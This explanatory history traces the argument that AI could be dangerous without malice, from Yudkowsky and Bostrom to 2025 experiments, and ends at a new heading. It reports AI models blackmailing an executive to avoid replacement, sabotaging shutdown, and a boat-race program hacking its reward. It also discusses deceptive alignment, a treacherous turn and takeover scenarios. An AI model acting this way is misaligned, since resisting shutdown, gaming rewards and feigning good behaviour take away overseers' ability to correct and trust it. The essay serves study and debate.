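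The documents suggest a more gradual change than the essays describe. According to the essays, in 2001 he regarded Friendly AI as a precaution for an unlikely case. But in *Creating Friendly AI* he wrote that the future of humanity was at stake and that the harm from failure could be arbitrarily large. He may have been more alarmed in 2001 than he remembered, or he may have written more cautiously for the public than he thought in private. The essays are more reliable on the direction of the change, since the emails of 1996 and 1998 show that he held the view he later renounced.

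The institute's stated purpose changed more slowly. In 2007 it became to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI and create a research community. From 2010 it included improving the odds that humanity would survive future technology. Around that time Yudkowsky and colleagues described the aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute's 2013 mission still allowed for it to build AI itself "as necessary".

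### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In May 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a way to decide what goals a Friendly AI should have, which he first called "Collective Volition" and later "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". He argued that programmers should build an AI that works out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The AI would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted, and programmers would not write down a list of values for it.

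The proposal draws on both sides of the 1998 exchange. The designers give the AI an aim connected to human beings, as Bostrom had asked, and do not trust it to find morality on its own. They also avoid permanently building in their own opinions, as Yudkowsky had wanted. A machine built this way in 1700 would not have had to enforce the morality of its time.

Nobody knows whether the improved wishes of billions of people would agree on anything important. The result might also depend on how the AI extrapolates those wishes, for example on which facts people learn first, in which case the programmers would still be choosing the values. An AI that made a small mistake in its model of human wishes could pursue that mistake with great power. Because Yudkowsky described a goal and not a method for programming it, these objections do not refute him, but they show how much work remained.

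### Why a group worried about AI began to teach reasoning

Yudkowsky needed colleagues and did not think he had found them on SL4. LessWrong's history page describes him as frustrated that the list's members could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried to teach people Bayes' theorem and failed, withdrew to do research alone, and made less progress than he had hoped. He then decided to teach the skills the research required until a community could find and train new researchers without him.

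Recruitment was an open aim from the start. On 30 April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. In its account of 2009, the institute called LessWrong a "key venue" for recruitment and said that many of its visiting fellows had discovered the institute there. A critic could see the writing on rationality as a lure for recruits. Yudkowsky also had a more personal reason to care about reasoning, since by his own account he had used a good mind to defend a potentially fatal plan for six years.

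He also believed that the problem left unusually little room for trial and error. Engineers usually learn from failures, but if an AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. Anyone who accepts that premise will put great weight on getting the reasoning right beforehand, while people who expect AI to improve gradually, with failures they can survive and study, have less reason to.

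### Bayes' theorem with numbers

Yudkowsky's best-known lesson, "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning" (2003), starts with a medical problem. Of the women who attend a routine screening at the age of forty, 1% have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who do not. The reader has to estimate how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer. Most doctors in earlier studies had guessed between 70% and 80%.

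It helps to imagine 10,000 women:

| | Positive test | Negative test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No cancer | 950 | 8,950 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,030 | 8,970 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,030 women with a positive test, 80 have cancer, so the answer is 80 / 1,030, or about 7.8%. In the notation of Bayes' theorem:

P(cancer | positive) = (0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078

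The doctors had mostly ignored how rare the disease was. The calculation is shorter with odds. Before the test, the odds of cancer are 1 to 99. A positive result is 80 / 9.6, or about 8.3, times as likely in a woman with cancer as in a woman without it, so it multiplies the odds by 8.3. A second positive result would multiply them by 8.3 again and raise the probability to about 41%, if the two tests' errors were independent.

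Rationalists learned from such examples to try to ask how probable any claim was before the evidence came in, and how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The figures in the cancer problem come from counts of patients, but no comparable data exist for superintelligence. Two people can therefore both apply the theorem correctly to the risk from AI and reach very different answers, because they started from different guesses.

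### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Yudkowsky wrote most of his planned book as blog posts. Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and an early copy of it lists 21 contributors, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. At least four of them (Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the cryptographer Hal Finney) had been on the Extropians list. Others were academic economists and philosophers. The blog's subject was human bias, which could interest people who had no opinion on the singularity.

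Yudkowsky's posts there became the Sequences. He wrote first about evidence, belief and common errors of judgement, including some of his own, and then about evolution, quantum physics and ethics. He finished the series in April 2009, a few months after his debate with Hanson.

By then Yudkowsky had moved to his own site, LessWrong, which began in February 2009 with his old posts as its first content. Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. LessWrong used software like Reddit's, so any member could post, and readers voted posts and comments up or down. Some of the early members came from SL4. At its peak the site had more than 15,000 page views a day, a small audience for a website but far larger than the one Yudkowsky had reached through a mailing list.

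### Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

On 28 February 2010 Yudkowsky published the first chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial novel that he finished on 14 March 2015. In his version, a scientist raises Harry, who arrives at Hogwarts determined to test magic by experiment. Many chapters take their titles and lessons from the psychology of bias. Readers could learn the ideas of the Sequences from the story, and some went on to LessWrong.

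The institute has a little evidence of the book's effect. It asked nearly everyone who gave more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first heard of the institute, and four named the fan fiction novel. But the survey covered donors rather than readers in general, and those four might have found the institute without the book.

### Roko's basilisk

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong member called Roko posted an argument that later became the site's best-known embarrassment. Its premise is that a future superintelligence will do great good, so more people die each day it is delayed. The superintelligence might then have a reason to punish people who had known it could exist and had not helped to build it, because fear of the punishment would have made them help. The threat can only influence people who have heard of the idea, so only they are in danger. Others named the argument "Roko's basilisk", after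 the mythical reptile that kills anyone who looks at it.

The argument relies on an unusual theory of decisions. By the time the superintelligence exists, the past is fixed, so punishing anyone takes effort and changes nothing. Roko's argument assumes that the machine would carry out the threat anyway, because people in the past could predict that it would. It also assumes that those people could predict the machine well enough and would give in. Someone who firmly refuses to give in to such threats removes the reason for making them. There is also no reason to prepare for this machine rather than one that punishes people for helping.

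Yudkowsky deleted the post, rebuked Roko and banned the topic for about five years. He later explained that he had never believed this version worked, but was appalled that someone who thought he had found a harmful idea would publish it. The ban failed to suppress the post, as the critical website RationalWiki kept a copy. Some members thought the censorship did more damage than the idea could. Many people first heard of LessWrong through the story, often told as if its members worshipped or feared a vengeful computer. The episode is evidence of how much power Yudkowsky had over the forum and how badly he misjudged the effect of using it, but it is poor evidence that rationalists in general believed the argument.

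### Slate Star Codex and the move away from LessWrong

Scott Alexander had been one of the most popular writers on LessWrong, under the name Yvain. On 13 February 2013 he published the first post on his own blog, Slate Star Codex. He wrote about psychiatry, medical studies, politics and why groups fail to cooperate, and only sometimes about AI. Readers could follow him for years without reading the Sequences. The blog became the community's main link to a wider public, and in 2020 it was the subject of a dispute with *The New York Times*.

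Many of LessWrong's core members stopped posting there at about the same time. According to the forum's history page, this was mostly a result of success. The institute had found enough support for Yudkowsky to return to research. The Center for Applied Rationality developed its techniques at workshops. Popular writers wanted their own blogs, where they did not have to consider whether a subject suited the forum. The community in the Bay Area, where the institute had moved from Georgia in 2005, had grown large enough for people to talk in person. Some SL4 veterans shared a house in Berkeley.

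Members wrote this explanation, and it leaves out less flattering causes. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, moderators banned one user in July 2014 for harassing others by voting down their posts in bulk. The same person apparently returned under another name in December, and the moderators banned another account for vindictive voting a year later. The voting system had helped good posts rise, but it also let a few determined people drive others away. These bans came after the exodus began, so they cannot have started it, but they gave people less reason to come back.

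In 2016, when activity on the forum was near its lowest, Anna Salamon and others began trying to revive it. The moderators turned off downvoting on 1 December that year.

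## The argument that AI could be dangerous without malice

By 2008 Yudkowsky believed that a badly designed superintelligence would kill everyone, but readers had to piece his reasons together from dozens of blog posts. Philosophers and computer scientists have since stated the argument more compactly, though never in one agreed version. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no standard text for a critic to answer. They founded Mechanize, a company whose opponents accuse it of helping to destroy the world, so they are hardly neutral. Most versions nevertheless share four premises:

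1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).
2. Agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom's 2012 paper gave it the name instrumental convergence.
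3. It is very hard to specify a goal that covers everything people value. Yudkowsky made the case in essays from 2007 onwards.
4. An AI could become so capable that nobody could stop it. Bostrom gave the fullest account in *Superintelligence* (2014).

Together these imply that an AI with a slightly wrong goal could take what people need to live, even if it hated no one. The argument also assumes that people will build AI that pursues goals at all. Early versions often left this fifth assumption unstated, but *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) makes it a separate step in its summary of MIRI's position.

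### The paperclip maximizer

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom imagined well-meaning programmers who make a mistake and build a superintelligence whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

The difficulty of specifying values explains the programmers' mistake. They presumably wanted paperclips for some ordinary purpose, but the goal they wrote didn't include everything else they cared about. Orthogonality explains why the machine keeps its silly goal even if it understands exactly what the programmers meant. Instrumental convergence explains why a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would harm people. People might switch it off or change its goal, which would mean fewer paperclips, and their bodies and farmland contain atoms it could use. The machine also needs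 a decisive advantage in capability, because otherwise people could unplug it.

Bostrom used the paperclip story to show what follows from the premises if an AI's goal has nothing to do with people, and an absurd goal serves that purpose as well as any other. The psychologist Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls the story preposterous. It is preposterous as a forecast, since no company trains an AI to maximize the number of one kind of object.

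### Orthogonality

Bostrom defined intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, which makes the orthogonality thesis hard to deny. For example, a programmer could reverse the scoring in a chess program and make it play as skilfully to lose as it had played to win. Bostrom allowed for exceptions. A system whose goal was to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system could not hold a complicated goal.

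Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understood what is right would be moved to do it. Yudkowsky assumed something close to this as a teenager. Bostrom answered that even if moral beliefs motivate every mind that has them, someone could still build a powerful planner that works without them.

His thesis is about which minds are possible, but the danger depends on which minds people are likely to build. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review, Collier, a rationalist who worries about AI herself, points out that the most advanced systems learn from text written by people, which carries human values and ways of thinking. She adds that when such systems have acted against people's interests, their motives have not been especially alien. For example, chatbots flatter their users because flattery keeps people using them. Orthogonality means that intelligence alone does not guarantee good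 goals, but it can't be used to estimate how often real systems will have bad ones.

### Whether an AI would pursue goals

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) recalls objecting to Yudkowsky in January 2025 that an AI that wanted to kill everyone would have to have wants. Their three-hour conversation was never made public. Gowers now considers the arguments he made then to be among the first that occur to people, and says they have well-known answers. The usual answer to this one is that "want" here describes behaviour. A chess program that defends its queen, recovers from setbacks and keeps finding ways to win behaves as if it wanted to win, whether or not it feels anything.

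Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, raised a more serious difficulty in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that people could get all the benefits of superintelligence from a large collection of AI services that each do a bounded task and then stop. One service might design a drug and another check the design. Such a collection could even automate AI research without any part of it having long-term plans for the world.

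Drexler was right that superhuman ability does not require a single agent with a lasting goal. But a company that has to give every instruction and check every result will often lose to one that lets its AI run a project for weeks. Collier notes that every major AI lab explicitly aims to build systems that form goals and carry out long-term plans. Drexler's proposal therefore works better as advice on what to build than as a prediction.

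### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro opened his 2008 paper with a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers took special care, he argued, it would resist anyone who tried to turn it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for other people's safety. It would do so because it could not win games while turned off and could win more of them with more computing power. He also argued that agents would protect their goals. For example, a book-lover would resist an arsonist's attempt to make her enjoy burning books, because by her present standards the change would be a disaster.

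Bostrom listed five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. He claimed only that they would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.

### The power-seeking theorems

Alex Turner and colleagues expressed part of this idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A small example shows most of it. An agent can either shut down, which leads to end state S, or stay on and later choose among end states A, B and C. Only the end state earns a reward, and the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution.

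Each of the four end states is then equally likely to have the highest reward. An optimal agent shuts down only if S is the best, so

P(staying on is optimal) = 3/4.

If an agent that stays on can reach *n* end states, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 1 as *n* grows, because staying on keeps more options open. If the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of A, B and C is worth 3/4 on average, while S is worth 1/2. Turner and colleagues define an agent's power roughly as how well it can do on average across many possible goals.

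The result holds even if the rewards are not chosen at random. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Staying on is optimal in 18 of them and shutting down in six. The theorems extend this kind of counting to larger environments with suitable symmetries.

The results rest on strong assumptions. The agent knows its environment completely and acts optimally, and the result about end states also requires it to care enough about the distant future. "Most" reward functions means most under a symmetrical way of counting them. Developers do not choose rewards at random, and one who gives S a reward of 1 and every other state 0 gets an agent that shuts down. The numbers also depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the example had three distinct shutdown states, the odds would be even. The agent in this model also does not have to fight anyone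 to stay on.

Turner has since warned readers against applying the theorems to real systems without further argument. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), he argued that reward in machine learning is a signal that changes a system's internal workings and doesn't necessarily become the system's goal. A trained system may be far from the optimal agent the theorems describe. In a follow-up paper that year, he and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many agents that do not act optimally, provided that someone could redirect them towards a wide range of outcomes. This addresses the objection about optimality but does not establish which goals training produces.

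### Critics of instrumental convergence

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that even if an agent's desires are random, rational choice favours options that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or lead to more choices later. He found no general tendency towards the other items on the list, and concluded that the tendencies he did find support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

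David Thorstad, another philosopher, points to a gap in the argument. Power may be useful for almost any goal, but it does not follow that an agent would seek enough of it to disempower humanity. Nearly everyone could use more money, for instance, but few people rob banks. Defenders can reply that most people have scruples and robbers often get caught, whereas an AI with the wrong goals might lack scruples, and one with a decisive advantage would not have to fear punishment. This is a good reply, but it means that instrumental convergence is alarming only when combined with the other premises.

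Arepo (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that writers have used the term so loosely that it may never have predicted anything. Arepo, who admits to not being an expert, adds that sweeping predictions like this one, made before there was any evidence, have usually failed. The charge of vagueness is fair to writers who use the term as if it settled what an AI will do, but less so to Turner's theorems, which are precise. Their weakness is that they describe an idealized agent.

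### Specifying human values

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a machine that grants wishes by resetting time until the specified outcome happens. A man's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and he wishes for her to be as far as possible from its centre. A gas main explodes and throws her body through the air. The machine did what he specified, but he forgot to specify that she should be alive. If he adds that, she might survive with terrible injuries. Each correction leaves out something else, because people value so many things they don't think to mention.

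In *Value Is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that leaving even one human value out of a machine's goals could ruin the future. A machine with every human value except a dislike of boredom might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. This claim goes further than the example of the wish, and it depends on the machine pursuing its goal to the extreme. People with incomplete ideas of what matters run hospitals and schools without disaster, partly because they cannot remake the world and others can correct them.

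In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker objected that a system intelligent enough to transform the world would not misunderstand a simple request. He thought that intelligence includes weighing conflicting aims and understanding what people mean. His objection works against the idea of a superintelligence that takes instructions literally because it can't understand what people mean. Chatbots already interpret ordinary requests well. But Bostrom's 1998 point still applies, because a system can understand a request without being motivated to fulfill it.

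### When training produces the wrong goal

Yudkowsky's early essays assumed that programmers would write down an AI's goal. Modern developers instead train systems by rewarding them or adjusting them towards good answers. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019) adapted the argument to this method. They distinguished the objective that developers use in training from any objective that the trained system pursues. Suppose developers train a system to find its way out of mazes in which every exit has a green sign. It may learn to look for exits or for green signs. Both earn the same reward in training, so the difference appears only in a maze with a green sign away from the exit.

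Human evolution is their model for such a mismatch. Natural selection favoured traits that spread people's genes, but it produced people who want food, sex and company for their own sake, and who use contraception.

Hubinger and colleagues also described a more troubling possibility, which they called deceptive alignment. A system might behave well in training for strategic reasons if it met three conditions:

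- It has a goal that extends beyond the next adjustment of its settings.
- It knows that its developers are selecting for a different goal, and roughly what that goal is.
- It expects the threat of modification to end at some point.

By behaving well during training, such a system protects its goal from change. If an honest system and a deceptive one are equally likely to pass a test, then by Bayes' theorem a pass does not change the odds that a system is deceptive. Developers would need other evidence, for example from inside the system. The paper presented this as a possibility to investigate, and its authors were unsure how often training would produce such a system.

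El Louadi regards AI systems' habit of flattering users as too much deference to people, the opposite of ruthlessness. The habit is evidence against the idea that today's systems are coldly indifferent, but it also illustrates the mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues described. Developers wanted helpful and truthful answers, and some systems learned to give answers that people like.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2025) argues that an AI could have alien motives and still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Developers would then need a system that reliably refrains from seizing power in the situations it encounters, which is a smaller task than capturing all human values. However, one of those situations may be a chance to seize power that no test can safely reproduce.

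### *Superintelligence* and a decisive advantage

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses several ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise, including AI, the copying of human brains into computers, and genetic selection. It also covers how fast that intelligence would grow and how people might control it. Bostrom divides methods of control into those that limit what an AI can do, such as confining it, and those that shape its goals. He warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts against people once it is strong enough to win.

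The first AI to pull far enough ahead would have what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world. Whether one project could get so far ahead depends largely on the speed of progress, for which he gave a simple formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the AI does most of the work, so that optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth is faster still. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel out, and the system improves at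 a steady pace with no explosion.

Nobody knows which of these cases is right. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a critical talk about Bostrom's book, begins with the physicists who asked before the first atomic test whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. They could calculate a satisfactory margin of safety because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. There is no equally well-understood law for an AI's recalcitrance, so people can use Bostrom's formula to organise the disagreement but not to settle it.

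### The speed of takeoff

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on Overcoming Bias in 2008, six years before Bostrom's book. Hanson noted that the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years when people were foragers, about every thousand years when they farmed, and about every fifteen years after the Industrial Revolution. Each change sped up growth by a factor of between 60 and 250. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months. Even so, Hanson did not expect one project to take over. He thought progress would come from many small improvements and much accumulated knowledge, which firms would copy, sell and share.

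Yudkowsky thought economic history was a poor guide to self-improving AI because no earlier process had improved the intelligence that drove it. Human brains are much like chimpanzee brains, yet a few changes took humans from the savannah to the Moon. He compared self-improving AI to the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 further neutrons and the reaction doubled every couple of minutes. If the figure had been slightly below one, the reaction would have died out. He thought a small team could cross a similar threshold and leave everyone else behind.

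Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky predicted modern AI very well. The leading systems needed enormous amounts of data and money, and several companies have kept pace with one another, much as Hanson expected. But a few general learning methods have achieved more than any store of hand-written knowledge, and a single system can do thousands of different tasks, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. These developments don't show what will happen once AI does most AI research.

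In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad argues that ideas usually get harder to find. He cites economists who found that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. He adds that even if AI sped up most of the work, the parts it could not speed up would hold back the rest. These are good reasons to expect recalcitrance to rise, but they do not show that it will rise faster than effort, because a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow.

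El Louadi supports the same conclusion with figures. He reports that annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while annual gains on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because scores cannot exceed 100% and gains must shrink as scores approach that limit.

The speed of AI progress matters because it affects whether people can learn from mistakes. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that opposing guests seldom disagreed about current facts or about whether extinction would be bad. In one comparison of two computer scientists, the optimist Yann LeCun expects gradual progress in which defences keep up with attacks,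 while the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy holds that an existential mistake allows no second try. The study covers only what people chose to say on one podcast, but it identifies forecasts and beliefs about causes as the areas where evidence could change minds.

### Carlsmith's estimate

In 2021 Carlsmith wrote a report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, that set out the argument as six premises about the period up to 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true.

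| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People become able to build, at a feasible cost, AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic position | 0.65 | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 0.80 | 52% |
| It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than versions that would but still look attractive to use | 0.40 | 21% |
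| Some of these systems do seek power on a large scale, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in 2022. The estimate covers only one kind of catastrophe and excludes, for example, people using AI to make weapons.

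Yudkowsky and Soares object that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages and hedging a little at each one. Six premises at 90% each multiply to 53%, while six at 80% multiply to 26%, and few people can tell an 80% feeling from a 90% one. The problem showed in the reviews of Carlsmith's report, where Thorstad's numbers came to about 0.00002% and Soares's to more than 77%.

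Each premise's probability must also assume that the earlier premises are true, which is easy to forget. Suppose someone considers two views equally likely: a pessimistic one, on which each of two premises has a probability of 0.9, and an optimistic one, on which each has 0.1. The probability that both premises are true is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, or 41%. Averaging the two views for each premise separately gives 0.5, and multiplying those averages gives only 25%. This is too low because, if the first premise is true, the pessimistic view becomes much more likely, and the probability of the second premise should rise from 0.5 to 0.82.

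Carlsmith stated his probabilities conditionally, so his method is valid. The objection is that people find conditional probabilities hard to judge, which can bias the total upwards or downwards. Anyone who gives a single figure for the whole argument has made the same judgements without showing them. His table is most useful for locating disagreements, because a reader who rejects the 5% can point to the row they dispute.

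### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares put the argument to a general audience in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They stress that developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody can simply write in good values. Like Hubinger and colleagues, they compare training with evolution. Transformer's *Book Review* singles out their example that nobody who knew only the principle of natural selection would have expected it to produce creatures that invent calorie-free sweeteners.

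Much of the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about an AI, Sable, that escapes control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not present the story as a prediction, because they expect a superintelligence to use methods that people have not thought of, much as the Aztecs could not have foreseen guns. They compare AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top one explodes and kills everybody, and no one knows which rung is the top. They therefore want an international authority to monitor any group of more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024, a ban on publishing research into more powerful AI methods, and treaties that countries would enforce by bombing data centres if necessary.

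Several people who also worry about AI risk found the book's reasoning incomplete. Transformer's review agrees that companies must at some point stop building more powerful AI, but finds no adequate explanation of why an AI with strange goals would exterminate humanity. It notes that humans have kept monkeys around. A reader commented that human activity endangers more than half of all primate species, mostly as a side effect of clearing forests for timber and farmland. This supports the claim that indifference can do great harm, but gives less support to the claim that it would kill everyone, because most of those species still exist.

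Collier focuses on how quickly AI improves. The book repeats Yudkowsky's old argument that humanity will get only one try, which she thinks holds only if AI leaps from subhuman to superhuman ability. The book gives this leap two sentences in its introduction. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments do not depend on such a leap.

He is partly right. Even if progress is gradual, there will be a first AI that could defeat humanity if it tried, and nobody will have seen how such a system behaves when it has the opportunity. Bostrom's treacherous turn does not require a sudden leap. But gradual progress would give people more chances to catch weaker systems that make the attempt too early, and better tools for studying the stronger ones. Without a fast takeoff, Yudkowsky and Soares can still argue that the danger is serious, but it is much harder to see how they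 could argue that catastrophe is nearly certain.

Collier also complains that Yudkowsky and Soares have kept the same conclusion although the technology has changed. In 2006 Yudkowsky expected programmers to write AI by hand and thought its values would go wrong as it improved itself. Now he and Soares expect alien values partly because AI is grown rather than written by hand. Keeping the conclusion is reasonable if there are good reasons for it in both cases, but Collier is right that they should explain why learning from human writing makes so little difference. Gowers, an outsider who read their book in 2026, finished it within a day and found it better than he expected from the reviews.

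### Pinker and Alexander

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's posts about AI, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined and listed his objections in writing. He argued that believers in doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

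Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his argument depends only on the common-sense idea that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He wrote that improvement must level off somewhere, but that nobody has given a good reason why it should do so at the human level. He added that AI systems that are better at translation also tend to be better at poetry and forecasting. He pointed out that Pinker had doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, each time shortly before AI improved again.

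Alexander has the better argument about whether AI can surpass people, but Pinker's point about experiments still matters for how quickly it could do so and how great its advantage would be. Even a superintelligence might have to wait months to see whether a new material or virus worked.

Pinker (2026) returned to the subject on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, an AI that seems safe cures diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way. Pinker also mocks Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction, which range from one in five to one in three, as "moods with decimal points". Robbins (2026) highlights the phrase in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard of the quarrel. It also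 fits the estimates by the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, but if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that it is small.

*AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), a podcast interview with Pinker that month, discussed whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Pinker has long said that it does not, and that people who fear AI are attributing the temperament of ambitious men to machines. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also holds that intelligence brings no particular desire. He expects an AI to seek power because power is useful for pursuing other goals, so Pinker's point does not answer his argument from instrumental convergence.

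Pinker's strongest objection, as Robbins summarises it, is that AI depends on people for chips and electricity, so it has a reason not to destroy them. That would restrain an AI for as long as it needed people. Alexander expects people to hand over control of that supply, and in the ending Pinker quotes, the AI covers the prairies and icecaps with its own factories and solar panels before it attacks.

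## Experiments and incidents that test the argument, 2016 to 2026

Until about 2016, no AI system was capable enough to test the argument that AI might be dangerous without malice. Researchers have since run many experiments, and in 2026 several AI systems attacked real organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skills. The results support the claim that an AI can do harm simply by pursuing a task, but they are much weaker evidence that a more capable AI would kill everyone.

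### The boat race and reward hacking

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described a program that had learned to play the computer game CoastRunners. It used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts itself to repeat those that earn a reward. The aim of the game is to finish a boat race quickly, but players score points by hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI used the points as the reward. The program found a lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit. It circled there, hitting them repeatedly, while its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats. On average it scored 20% more than human players.

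Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a system scores well on the measure its developers gave it without doing what they wanted. DeepMind (2020) explained that the reward for hitting targets had made circling the best strategy, so the program had not malfunctioned.

This particular mistake has a mathematical remedy. The designer gives every position on the course a number, Φ, which rises towards the finish, and rewards each move by the change:

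reward = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

A boat that goes in a circle ends where it began, so its rewards add up to zero. (If the program values later rewards less than earlier ones, the formula needs a small correction.) But the remedy works only if the designer can measure how close each situation is to the desired result, which is easy in a boat race but very hard for a request such as "write me an honest report".

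The boat is a good example of Wiener's machine with the wrong purpose. It doesn't test whether understanding would help, because the program didn't understand what a race was.

### Language models under test in 2025

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from enormous amounts of human writing. By 2025 companies were also using them as agents that send emails, write software and carry out long tasks. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

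Nobody had told the models to protect themselves, so this resembles the self-preservation that Omohundro predicted. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. In a further test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the model had simply received conflicting orders, and said the resistance disappeared when they told it that the shutdown took priority. Palisade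 later reported that some models interfered even when the instructions told them not to.

The conflicting-orders explanation is a weaker rebuttal than it seems, since Omohundro's chess robot also resists being turned off only so that it can win games. But if a clear instruction is usually enough to stop a model from resisting, its tendency to resist is weak.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and did not tell them about the flaws. The trained model then gave malicious answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. It sometimes proposed that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no malicious answers to these questions, and neither did a model trained on similar examples in which users had asked for insecure code for a security class.

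This result shows how badly developers can misjudge the effects of training, but it does not fit the paperclip story, in which Yudkowsky and Bostrom described machines that are indifferent to people. Betley's model behaved more like a human villain, probably because it had learned from human writing which kinds of bad behaviour go together.

### Models that follow the grader

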